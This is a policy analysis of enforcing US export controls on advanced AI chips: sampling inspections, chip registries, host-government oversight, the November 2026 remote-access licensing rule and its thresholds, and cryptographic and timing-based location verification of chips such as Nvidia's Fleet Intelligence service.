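An officer who examined all 1,000 servers in Johor would be there for weeks. Examining a random sample is much quicker, and probability theory gives the size it needs to be. Let N be the number of servers the operator has declared, d the number missing and n the number the officer checks. The chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every server in the sample is still there.

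For 1,000 declared servers, the officer needs these samples to have a 95 percent chance of finding a gap:

| Servers missing | Servers to check | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 10 | 258 | 21.5 hours |
| 1 | 950 | 79 hours |

The five minutes per check is a guess. At that speed, an officer can catch a large theft in a morning but needs days to catch a small one, and the small one would take much longer at any other speed too. The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of servers missing, not the size of the site, so 29 checks would also be enough for 10,000 servers with 1,000 missing. BIS therefore has to decide how big a loss it wants to catch. Ten H100 servers are worth about $2.8 million at the price in the Lui case. An officer with one day on site can't be sure of finding that ten are missing, though a sample of 29 would still have about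 a one-in-four chance.

The officer has to choose serial numbers from the declared list herself, on the spot, and then ask to see those machines. If she instead picks 29 of the machines standing in the hall, she can't detect missing ones, because every machine she picks is there. She also has to be able to enter every hall.

The formula assumes that the inspector can always tell a real server from a dummy. Suppose the 100 missing servers have been replaced with dummies, and she recognises each dummy only half the time. Her 29 checks would then have about a 77 percent chance of exposing the fraud, and she would need about 58 to get back to 95 percent. If she never recognises a dummy, more checks won't help.

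The 77 percent estimate may be too high, because it depends on an officer having an independent chance of spotting each dummy. In practice, an officer either knows what to look for or doesn't. If half of all officers would spot every dummy and the other half none, the chance of detection falls to about 48 percent, and checking more servers barely helps. Training officers or having them switch the servers on would work better.

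The same formula applies to the choice of sites. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). If all of them were running and three were hiding a diversion, officers visiting 20 at random would have a 43 percent chance of visiting at least one of the three. Good intelligence could raise that chance a lot, so the analysts' haphazard choice of targets matters a great deal.

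### Accounts between visits

A visit establishes what was in the building on one day. A running account covers the time between visits. The owner starts from an agreed count and records every change:

closing stock = opening stock + receipts − transfers − scrapped units

If the Johor operator starts the year with 1,000 servers, receives 200, sends 60 to another site and scraps 15, it should have 1,125 at the end. An officer who arrives in January knows what number to expect, and the other site's account should show 60 arrivals.

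The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used accounts like this to check that countries don't divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. Nuclear inspectors have to allow for measurement error because they can't weigh large amounts of powder exactly, but servers can be counted, so a discrepancy of even one needs an explanation.

A registry would track every chip in one place. Each chip would have a unique number, and its owner would have to report selling or moving it. In 2023 Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed that BIS combine a registry of exported AI chips with inspections of a random sample. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues suggested an international registry in 2024. Similarly, the US Defense Security Cooperation Agency already requires inventories by serial number and assessments of the buyer's storage sites for certain weapons that the US sells to foreign governments.

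A chip registry would make it much harder to show inspectors the same machines twice. A company could let an officer count 200 servers in one building in March, then truck them to another before a visit in May. Each visit would seem in order, but the registry would show the same serial numbers in both places.

A registry would also help officials work backwards from a find such as the Blackwell servers in Shanghai. Gigabyte's records covered those servers only as far as Malaysia, but officials could have used a registry to look up the last owner to report having them. That company would have had to explain the loss, even if nobody could prove how the servers left.

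An entry in a registry is still only a statement by the owner. Chips do fail, so an operator that wants to sell 50 servers can falsely report them as scrapped. The registry would need proof of destruction, such as the return of the dead processors to the manufacturer. Without inspections, the registry would amount to a series of end-use statements, although lying every month in a way that matches suppliers' records is harder than lying once.

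The monthly reports on sales to American-owned companies in Southeast Asia and Brazil could supply the receipts if they included serial numbers, which sellers already have. A bigger obstacle may be that foreign companies and their governments would not like the US government to hold a list of where all their computing power is.

### What host governments can add

A host government could hold such a list itself, and its own police and customs officers don't need anybody's consent to enter a warehouse.

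Malaysia has only part of what it would need to inspect chips after delivery. Its permit rule of July 2025 covers American AI chips that leave the country, but nobody needs a licence to bring them in, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The government can punish a company that ships chips out without a permit, but it has no record of which chips should be in the country. In November 2026 its trade ministry began checking with customs whether chips had been re-exported and, if so, whether this was lawful. Other enforcement agencies would help, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026). Customs records will show the exporters who declared AI chips, but probably not those who wrote "adapters" on the form, as the Texas smugglers did.

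Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has also said that data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The disclosures would cover chips received and the permits would cover transfers abroad, so the account would lack only moves within Malaysia and scrapped units.

Power use is a cruder check. If 100 of a site's 1,000 H100 servers were removed, its full-load draw would fall by about a megawatt. But idle servers draw much less power than busy ones, so a drop of that size could just reflect lower use that month. Power data would be much more useful for checking a buyer like OBON, which allegedly had almost nowhere to run its servers.

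Ministry staff also visit data centres. When reporters asked about visits to sites that house Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, the ministry said the visits were part of its regular monitoring and did not clear the company. The ministry was right, since a visit proves little unless the visitors have a list of serial numbers to check against the chips.

Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, said of advanced chips in the city's data centres that "we know exactly how they are deployed", according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. But Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and only about 1 percent of the chips were in use there, so even perfect tracking in Singapore would miss nearly all the chips Nvidia sells through it.

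Singapore has allowed American officials to carry out checks there, and Wong offered to help with more. But when officials from both countries visited Megaspeed in 2025, they could count only what was in Singapore. Many of the company's servers had gone to Malaysia, where Singapore cannot authorize inspections.

The three governments don't seem to have shared much information either. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Singapore's authorities later said they had received limited information or assistance from the United States. In November 2026 Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because Malaysia had no credible evidence and no foreign government had made a formal request. A list of the serial numbers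 of the chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed would have given Malaysian officials a place to start.

In the United Arab Emirates, the United States has relied mainly on choosing trustworthy companies. BIS says its agreement with the Emirates sets "strong security conditions" for American chips. According to Warren's letter, BIS gave G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, access to advanced chips without a licence in 2026, despite reported concerns about diversion to China. The November rule then required licences for the Emirates but exempted transactions involving only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight.

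A few large companies with a few large sites are much easier to inspect than dozens of start-ups. But G42's chairman is also the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, so an Emirati inspector who found servers missing would have to report one of the most powerful men in his own government. American officers should count the servers there themselves, also because the Emirates broke a promise not to re-export Swiss grenades.

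### Hosts and diamond exporters

Governments that host data centres have a better reason to stop smuggling than some diamond-exporting countries do. When dealers in the Republic of Congo passed off foreign stones as local ones, the country's exports grew. When smugglers move a server from Johor to Shenzhen, Malaysia loses the rent and electricity payments for it. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and it needs a steady supply of American chips to fill the buildings.

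The threat against a careless host is also more believable than under the Kimberley Process, which needs a consensus to exclude anyone. The United States tightened its rules on five countries by itself and said that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Investors can react even faster. YTL Power, which runs data centres in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value within days in November 2026 as investors tried to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed.

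The threat of tighter American rules does less to make host governments look for missing chips. Singapore allowed an American check in 2025 and still came under the same licence requirement as Indonesia. A Malaysian official who found 500 servers missing would give Washington a reason to tighten the rules further, and might lose his country some investment. Diamond producers have a similar motive to keep quiet, but they have to publish production and trade figures that outsiders can test, while no host country has to publish anything comparable about AI chips.

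BIS could fairly easily encourage governments to report missing chips by promising that a government that reports them promptly, with their serial numbers, will not face harsher licence reviews as a result.

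## Chips that are rented out instead of resold

An officer can confirm that all 1,000 servers are in place in Johor without learning who uses them. An engineer in Hangzhou can log in to a server in Malaysia, train a model on it and download the result while the server stays in its rack. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) opens with a case like this, in which a chip never moves but still serves a customer in a restricted country. A certificate of the chip's location would be true but would not cover this remote use.

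A Chinese company that rents computing power instead of smuggling chips needs no false labels, the machines stay under warranty, and the arrangement appeared to be lawful until November 2026. National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as BIS tightened sales to China. BIS (2026) said the November 2026 rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Section 744.24 of the export regulations is supposed to do this.

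### When a sale needs a licence

Section 744.24 covers exports, re-exports and transfers of advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to data centres abroad. The sender needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no licence exceptions are available.

The control covers every country except the United States. A chip installed in Texas has not left the country, so National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not apply to a Chinese company that rents it there.

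In Johor, most new servers need a licence under the separate requirement for five countries. Section 744.24 still matters there because it also covers servers that arrived earlier, if their use changes. WilmerHale points out that it has no exception for data centres run by American companies. In Frankfurt or Tokyo, it may be the only licence requirement that applies.

Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one H100 gives:

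12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre needs 758 H100s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks, to exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP. The threshold applies only to the computing power that companies from restricted countries can access, so a site with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below it.

Ninety-five H100 servers draw slightly under a megawatt, whereas BIS's guidance of May 2025 had directed sellers' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new figure.

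The threshold still allows substantial training runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The same run would take about five months on 757 H100s. Leading models now need far more, but a company could also rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators. The count covers only one data centre or one linked group, so the five rentals would not be added together.

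### Whose access counts

Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at the same site. Together they rent 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold, but each rents only 1.6 million.

Law firms describe the threshold in ways that lead to different answers. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive, which suggests adding all ten together. A National Law Review article (2026) describes access for "a company", which suggests counting each one separately. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also uses the singular and advises operators to track computing power for each customer group. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists how access is added up among the main points companies should address in comments to BIS, due by 19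 January 2027.

The right reading is probably to add all tenants together. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes BIS's description of the control, which refers to data centres that supply significant volumes of computing power to "companies" in the plural. Counting each company separately would also let a site serve only Chinese tenants, as long as each one stayed small. Until BIS settles the point, an operator that counts each tenant separately is taking a risk.

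BIS also adds up access across linked data centres, even if the link is only digital. Linked data centres are separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator rents 400 H100s to Chinese companies in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta, and runs the two sites as one pool, the total is 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold. If the sites are independent, neither exceeds it.

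Cloud companies commonly run many sites through one control system, so how BIS interprets "unified whole" will matter a great deal. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves restricted-country customers from the rest. Splitting a customer's computing across unconnected sites would hamper the training of a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would be much less of a problem for a customer that only runs a finished model for its users.

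### Indirect access and later changes

The control covers access "to or for" a restricted-country company, so the company need not be the one that logs in. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says in the rule's introduction that this includes customers from other countries that train models for such a company, help train them or provide them to it. A Dutch firm that rents 1,000 H100s in Johor to train a model for a Shenzhen carmaker would be covered. The wording about providing models could also cover a Dutch firm that trains a model for its own purposes and later sells a copy in Shenzhen. The operator that rented it the chips may then have served a restricted-country company without any way of knowing it.

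The servers' use can also change after delivery. The operator might install them for a Malaysian bank and rent them to a Chinese company a year later. BIS treats this change as a transfer within the country, which needs its permission. Whoever has the servers at that point must get the permission, even if it took no part in the original sale.

Since 19 November, a supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that restricted use above the threshold will need a licence, and that the party putting the servers to that use must get it (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). The notice makes it harder for an operator to claim ignorance later, but it doesn't alert the supplier when the use has changed.

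Assembling a product abroad doesn't remove the control either. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but a seller can't rely on that exemption if it knows at any point in the chain that the use is restricted.

### What the exporter must collect

The exporter has to be able to give BIS the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns them. According to National Law Review, BIS wrote the ownership part to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland & Knight reads the test as covering control as well as ownership. Control is harder to establish, because a lender or a dominant customer can control a firm without holding any shares.

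An operator that never checked its customers raises the same red flag as one that refuses to answer. This gives operators a good reason to keep records, but it also favors those that give a plausible false answer over those that admit they don't know.

### Recommendation systems and the 90-day deadline

Shops and social media companies use recommendation systems to choose which products or videos to show each person. Data centres that give restricted-country companies access only for such systems are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The report must include the customer, the total TPP and the checks the exporter has made. The systems may only rank, filter or suggest, so any that generate text, images, audio, video or software are excluded.

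The operator will find it hard to confirm that chips are used for "nothing except" the exempt purpose, because a chip that ranks videos in the evening can train a language model overnight. Katten also notes that the rule's introduction seems to let operators already serving recommendation systems continue for only 90 days before they need a licence, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers existing services.

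Those 90 days apply to any data centre that was already providing "significant" computing power to restricted-country companies before 19 November 2026. To continue, it must obtain a licence by about 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". The rule doesn't define "significant", but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that more than 12 million TPP would count. The operator must have the licence by the deadline, so applying in February would probably be too late.

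### A reseller in Kuala Lumpur

Suppose the Johor operator is buying a hundred H100 servers. It will rent 40 to the Malaysian arm of a Chinese games company and 60 to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur. The reseller has one customer for all 60, a robotics firm registered in Singapore. That firm belongs to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a company in Shenzhen.

| | Chips | TPP |
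|---|---|---|
| Games company, direct | 320 | 5,066,240 |
| Robotics firm, through the reseller | 480 | 7,599,360 |
| Total | 800 | 12,665,600 |

If BIS adds restricted-country customers together, the data centre will be over the threshold. The operator knows only about the games company, so it believes the data centre will be at 5.1 million. The reseller may know about Shenzhen but doesn't know that the operator has another Chinese tenant. The exporter can therefore receive the wrong total even if neither of them lies.

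| | Exporter | Operator | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the servers? | Delivery record, perhaps a visit | Sees them daily | Takes the operator's word |
| How many has each tenant rented? | What the operator reports | Knows for its direct tenants | Knows for its own customers |
| Who has signed and who pays? | The operator | The games company and the reseller | The robotics firm |
| Who owns the tenant? | Copies of other people's checks | Has checked the games company and the reseller | Company register and the robotics firm's declaration |
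| Who logs in? | Nothing | Accounts and network addresses, perhaps only the reseller's | Its customer's accounts |
| What are the chips computing? | Nothing | Power use and traffic, rarely the content | Depends on the service it sells |

Ownership checks first fail at the reseller. BIS expects checks on the data centre's customers, and the reseller is a customer with Malaysian owners, so the operator can truthfully report one tenant with a Chinese parent and one without, and the exporter's file will look complete. But the control covers access through intermediaries, so an exporter who notices that one reseller is taking 60 percent of the machines ought to ask who is behind it. Katten lists "an opaque reseller or broker arrangement" among what can trigger the licence requirement.

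The second break is at the holding company. The reseller can find the holding company's name in Singapore's company register but can't look up its shareholders in the same way, so it has to rely on what the robotics firm declares. The robotics firm's bank has probably asked who the real owner is, but the bank is not part of the sale, and nobody in the sale is entitled to see what the bank was told.

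Ownership can also change during the lease. If the Shenzhen company bought the robotics firm six months after the servers arrived, every statement in the exporter's file would still have been true when it was signed. Megaspeed also changed hands, but it moved out of Chinese ownership.

The operator's technical records give only limited evidence of what a tenant is using the chips for. If the operator rents out whole servers, the tenant installs its own software, and the operator sees little except power use, temperature and the volume of data traffic. If it also runs the software that assigns work to the chips, it can see how many each job uses and for how long. Several hundred chips running at near-constant power for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, are probably training a model, while use that rises and falls with the time of day suggests a service with human customers. A tenant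 who wanted to hide a training run could make this pattern less clear, with some loss of efficiency, so the operator can't be sure how the chips are being used without proof from the chips themselves.

Login addresses are a poor test of ownership. BIS's rule depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, which can't be determined from a network address. The robotics firm's engineers may work in Singapore, in which case their addresses would be Singaporean. A German customer's engineer who logged in during a trip to Shanghai would set off an alarm, although her employer is free to rent as many chips as it likes.

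The operator therefore knows best how much computing power each contract covers, and the reseller knows best who is using its share. An exporter should seek a signed statement from each and have both renewed during the lease. Katten recommends contracts that ban restricted-country use and resale, with rights to audit, suspend and terminate. An outright ban on resale would be simplest, but it would put honest resellers out of business. These resellers are also likely to resist naming their customers, because an operator with the list could offer those customers a lower price. An outside auditor could hold the names, add up the restricted-country total and tell the operator only the result.

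### Whether the 2023 rule already covered rentals

BIS says some of these rentals needed a licence all along. Since November 2023, section 744.23 has required one for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. In the introduction to the November 2026 rule, BIS writes that this requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where such a company receives the chips or is their end user. In its view, the 2023 requirement also applies if the company bought the chips through someone else, or if it is the only or main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the centre's computing power.

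The two controls catch different sites:

| Site | Chinese company rents | Older control, as BIS reads it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 H100s | 120 (60 percent, 1.9 million TPP) | Licence needed | Below the threshold |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 (10 percent, 15.8 million TPP) | Not the main user | Licence needed |

BIS can fairly argue that the word "for" covers some rentals. If a data centre fills a building with chips because one Chinese company has agreed to rent nearly all of them, it is reasonable to say that the chips were for that company. If the word didn't cover such deals, a barred buyer could have a cooperating firm take delivery of the chips and lease them to it.

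Several law firms dispute that the 2023 rule meant this. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that US export controls did not bar such rentals before November 2026. It cites a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, and BIS's reaffirmation of that position in 2014. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of past deployments "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney says more cautiously that the earlier rules "arguably" left remote access open.

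BIS's later guidance gives little support to its position that the rule covered rentals. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that traders had been unsure whether the older controls survived when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that the controls had survived, but it described the requirement as covering exports "to" companies with restricted-country headquarters or parents. The guidance was about a different question, so the wording isn't decisive, but it would be an odd way to describe a rule that also covered rentals.

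The lawyers seem to have the stronger argument. A company that asked in 2024 whether it could rent out chips would have found two BIS statements that computing capacity was outside the rules, and a newer control, from 2023, that didn't mention renting. BIS could answer that both statements were about cloud computing in general and that the 2023 control was about chips. A court might accept that answer if a data centre was built for a single Chinese tenant and the seller knew about the tenant. It would be harsh on a seller who had only heard that one tenant took 55 percent.

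If a company broke the older requirement as BIS interprets it, BIS advises the company to disclose this voluntarily. Disclosure may reduce a penalty, but it also gives the government evidence about sales the company believed were lawful. Katten advises speaking to a lawyer first. Chinese companies lease so much of Johor's data-centre capacity that many suppliers may have to decide whether to disclose.

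### Whether BIS can license a service

WilmerHale also argues that the new rule appears to expand BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the export of chips to a service that foreign companies provide with them. The customer of that service receives no chip, software or technology.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS presents the new control as a logical extension of the old ones. It has mostly attached the licence to the chips. BIS's legal case looks strong when an American firm ships servers knowing that they will serve Chinese tenants above the threshold, since governments have long refused exports because of what will happen to the goods. The case is more open to dispute when an operator changes tenants. BIS's regulations already define a transfer within a country to include a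 change in how an item is used, but it is hard to argue that a server has been transferred when its owner, building and function stay the same and only the person logging in changes.

The rule's legal basis is weakest for existing services. An operator that rented its servers to a Chinese company in 2025 and continues the lease unchanged exports nothing in 2027. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. BIS still appears to expect to enforce the deadline by threatening "future export restrictions". That threat could sway a Malaysian operator even if it doubts that Washington can forbid the lease, because it will need new chips in two years.

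Congress has considered settling the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreign adversaries' remote access to controlled technology, including AI chips, through cloud services. BIS supported the bill, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the bureau thought it needed a change in the law. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026. If it is not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

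If a later Congress passes the bill, BIS would have much clearer authority over rentals from then on. Defendants accused of earlier unlicensed rentals would probably cite the new law as evidence that BIS had lacked that authority.

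## Chips that report their own identity and location

After delivering a server, an exporter can no longer observe it, and any later information about it comes from people with a stake in the sale. But the server's chips can exchange messages with a remote computer over a network. If the owner can't fake the chips' messages, the exchange provides some of the observation that exporters lack, and it can run automatically every day.

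### Proving which chip it is

Security engineers call the basic technique device attestation. For one processor in the Johor data centre, it works like this:

1. At the factory, the maker puts a secret number, the private key, into the chip. It records the matching public key against that chip's identity. The private key can sign messages, and anyone with the public key can check a signature but not produce one.
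2. A checking server sends the chip a challenge, a long random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip signs the challenge together with a report on its own state, such as the version of its built-in software.
4. The server checks the signature against the maker's records and compares the reported state with what the maker has approved.

The challenge has to be new each time. Otherwise an owner could record a valid reply, ship the chip to Shenzhen and then play back the recording.

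A valid reply proves that somebody used this chip's key after the server sent the challenge. If the key has never left the chip, the reply also proves that the chip exists, has power and can reach the network. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have sent a valid reply, and moving a serial-number sticker with a hair dryer would not have moved the key. But the reply doesn't show who owns the chip, who rents it or where it is. Nvidia can confirm from its records that it made the chip, but linking the chip to a buyer also requires a record of who received it.

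### Working out distance from a reply

Timing the reply gives some information about location. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go out and come back:

maximum distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a trusted server in Singapore, which engineers call a landmark, sends the challenge and receives a valid reply 5 milliseconds later. The chip is then within 750 km of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from both Singapore and Johor, so a reply from there takes at least 17 milliseconds. Light moves about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the realistic minimum is higher:

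| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply | Fastest reply through fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | 30 km | 0.2 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 2.1 ms | 3.1 ms |
| Jakarta | 900 km | 6 ms | 9 ms |
| Southern Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 17 ms | 26 ms |

A limit of 10 milliseconds would therefore still rule out China and leave honest operators some room for slow equipment. It would not reveal a move from Johor to Kuala Lumpur, although the November 2026 rule also covers transfers within Malaysia.

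An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the method can show that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away. A reply after 40 milliseconds leaves the chip's location unproven, because it might come from Shenzhen or from a Johor data centre with a bad connection. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away.

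Despite this limitation, showing that a chip is near Singapore is enough to show that it isn't in China. The 2025 CNAS report by Grunewald and Fist, which also estimated smuggling, proposed software that would let owners prove this.

A relay computer in Singapore does not help a smuggler whose chip is in Shenzhen, as long as only the chip can sign. The relay would have to forward the landmark's challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The time the chip spends signing also counts toward the measured delay, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the chip's possible distance from the landmark. A designer can reduce this delay by having the chip sign once to agree a temporary secret with the landmark, then use that secret for a much faster timed reply. The secret must also stay inside the chip, or a computer in Singapore could use a copy of it to reply.

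The calculation is less conclusive where countries are close together. In IAPS's worked example, a message from a chip in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Osaka. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which excludes China. At light speed, the limit is 1,400 km, which includes Shanghai, about 1,360 km away. The example therefore shows that the chip is outside China only if nobody has a link faster than fibre. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem.

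In a moderate amount of experimenting, IAPS found that the stricter light-speed limit might fail to clear chips whose reported location is accurate in more than half of cases. Its estimate that several dozen landmarks would cover the world assumes that officials place them carefully, with more near restricted countries.

Some methods instead estimate a chip's most likely position from past network delays. These estimates can be more precise, but an owner can distort them by slowing some replies or using a private line faster than the public internet. IAPS cites experiments in which added delays moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using records of internet routes as a further check near sensitive borders. For export controls, the physical limit is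 a better basis for decisions even though it is less precise, and the estimates can help choose which sites to visit.

### Trials and cost

Grunewald told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that researchers had demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls the H100 prototype rudimentary, but H100s already contain the keys, so adding the check doesn't require a new chip.

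*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a different trial, which did not use the built-in keys. It covers rented chips whose attestation functions the customer can't access. It identifies each chip from tiny differences in speed between its processing blocks, which form a pattern that another chip doesn't reproduce. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) uses the same general idea. In the first trial, the method used 167 public landmarks and placed an old Nvidia V100 within 270 km of its declared site and a newer B200 within 44 km. The B200's result was closer mainly because it had more landmarks nearby.

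Either result would easily distinguish Johor from Shenzhen. The test also rejected all 11 decoys, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A method that wrongly accepted one decoy in five would still reject 11 in a row about 9 percent of the time.

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million, roughly the price of four H100 servers, to set up and run for several years. The estimate probably excludes the staff who would investigate failed checks. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judged timed signals the cheapest of the options in a bill before Congress, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

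More secure hardware would take longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes sealing an existing chip into a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that both sides trust. The chip could destroy itself if somebody tried to extract the key. The paper estimates that development would take one to two years, and that mass production and fitting to existing chips would take another year. Data-centre owners might reasonably hesitate to install such hardware, because a clumsy repair could destroy a $30,000 processor.

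### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described an optional Nvidia software update that would verify a chip's location using its confidential-computing features, which protect data while the chip is processing it. Nvidia made the finished service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available at no charge in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

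CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) describes a small program that customers install on their servers. It collects power use, temperature, settings and network delay, and the data is signed with the chip's certificate before it goes to Nvidia's checking server. The tool does not use satellite positioning, which works badly inside data centres. IAPS estimates that faking a GPS signal costs about $200.

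In early November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the tool if they want to be official partners, a status that brings preferential access to chips. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the tool did not share a chip's location with Nvidia or the US government by default. An Nvidia spokesperson had said earlier that regulators who wanted data would ask the users.

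On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, outside the United States. BIS will be able to audit the results. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes a program that sends data to a platform Nvidia manages. It presents the program as a way for customers to prove compliance, not for Nvidia to hunt smugglers by itself. It is unclear how much Nvidia would learn without asking customers. If its platform holds signed network delays, Nvidia could presumably work out at least which country a chip is in, whatever the default setting.

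The service covered more than 100,000 chips by then, fewer than Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone. The new requirement covers only buyers that are neoclouds. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports no penalties for operators that don't comply.

The tool can't find a smuggled chip if its new owner never installs the program. The 74 servers that left Taiwan would not have reported. In such cases, the tool would help only if Nvidia treated missing reports as a warning. At any time, some chips will not report because they are broken or awaiting repair. If 2 percent of the 8,000 chips at a 1,000-server site didn't report on a normal day, Nvidia would expect about 160 missing reports. The loss of 100 servers would add roughly 800 more, which would be hard to miss.

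New sales are harder to check, because a buyer can say its servers are still in boxes. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that timed replies reveal little about chips during shipping and storage. OBON's alleged replicas were in storage. A seller could require every chip to report within, say, 60 days of delivery, and refuse further orders until they all do. Avellar also suggests using timed replies as a first check, followed by a video inspection or a visit when something looks wrong.

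Nvidia's control of both the records and the checking server is a weakness regardless of the cryptography, because the company that sells the chips would be telling BIS that its customers still have them. Nvidia has a strong incentive to build a tool that works, since another scandal would be expensive, but less incentive to pursue a large customer over 300 chips that have stopped reporting. Avellar lists BIS and independent auditors as alternatives, and an auditor with its own landmarks could check a sample of chips without relying on Nvidia's conclusions.

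### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make some form of chip tracking compulsory. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips before export. It would also oblige licence holders to report credible information that a chip had been diverted. A looser July 2025 redraft, published by the House Rules Committee, would give the department a year to impose that reporting duty.

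The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 also allows a year for the main requirement, and it lets Commerce choose between mechanisms. Its definition, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them. The criticism is fair, given what the Super Micro brokers allegedly did with their notice.

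The choice of mechanism matters more than the deadline. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include company attestations, inspections and timed signals. If Commerce accepted a company's attestation, the law would add another signed statement to the exporter's file.

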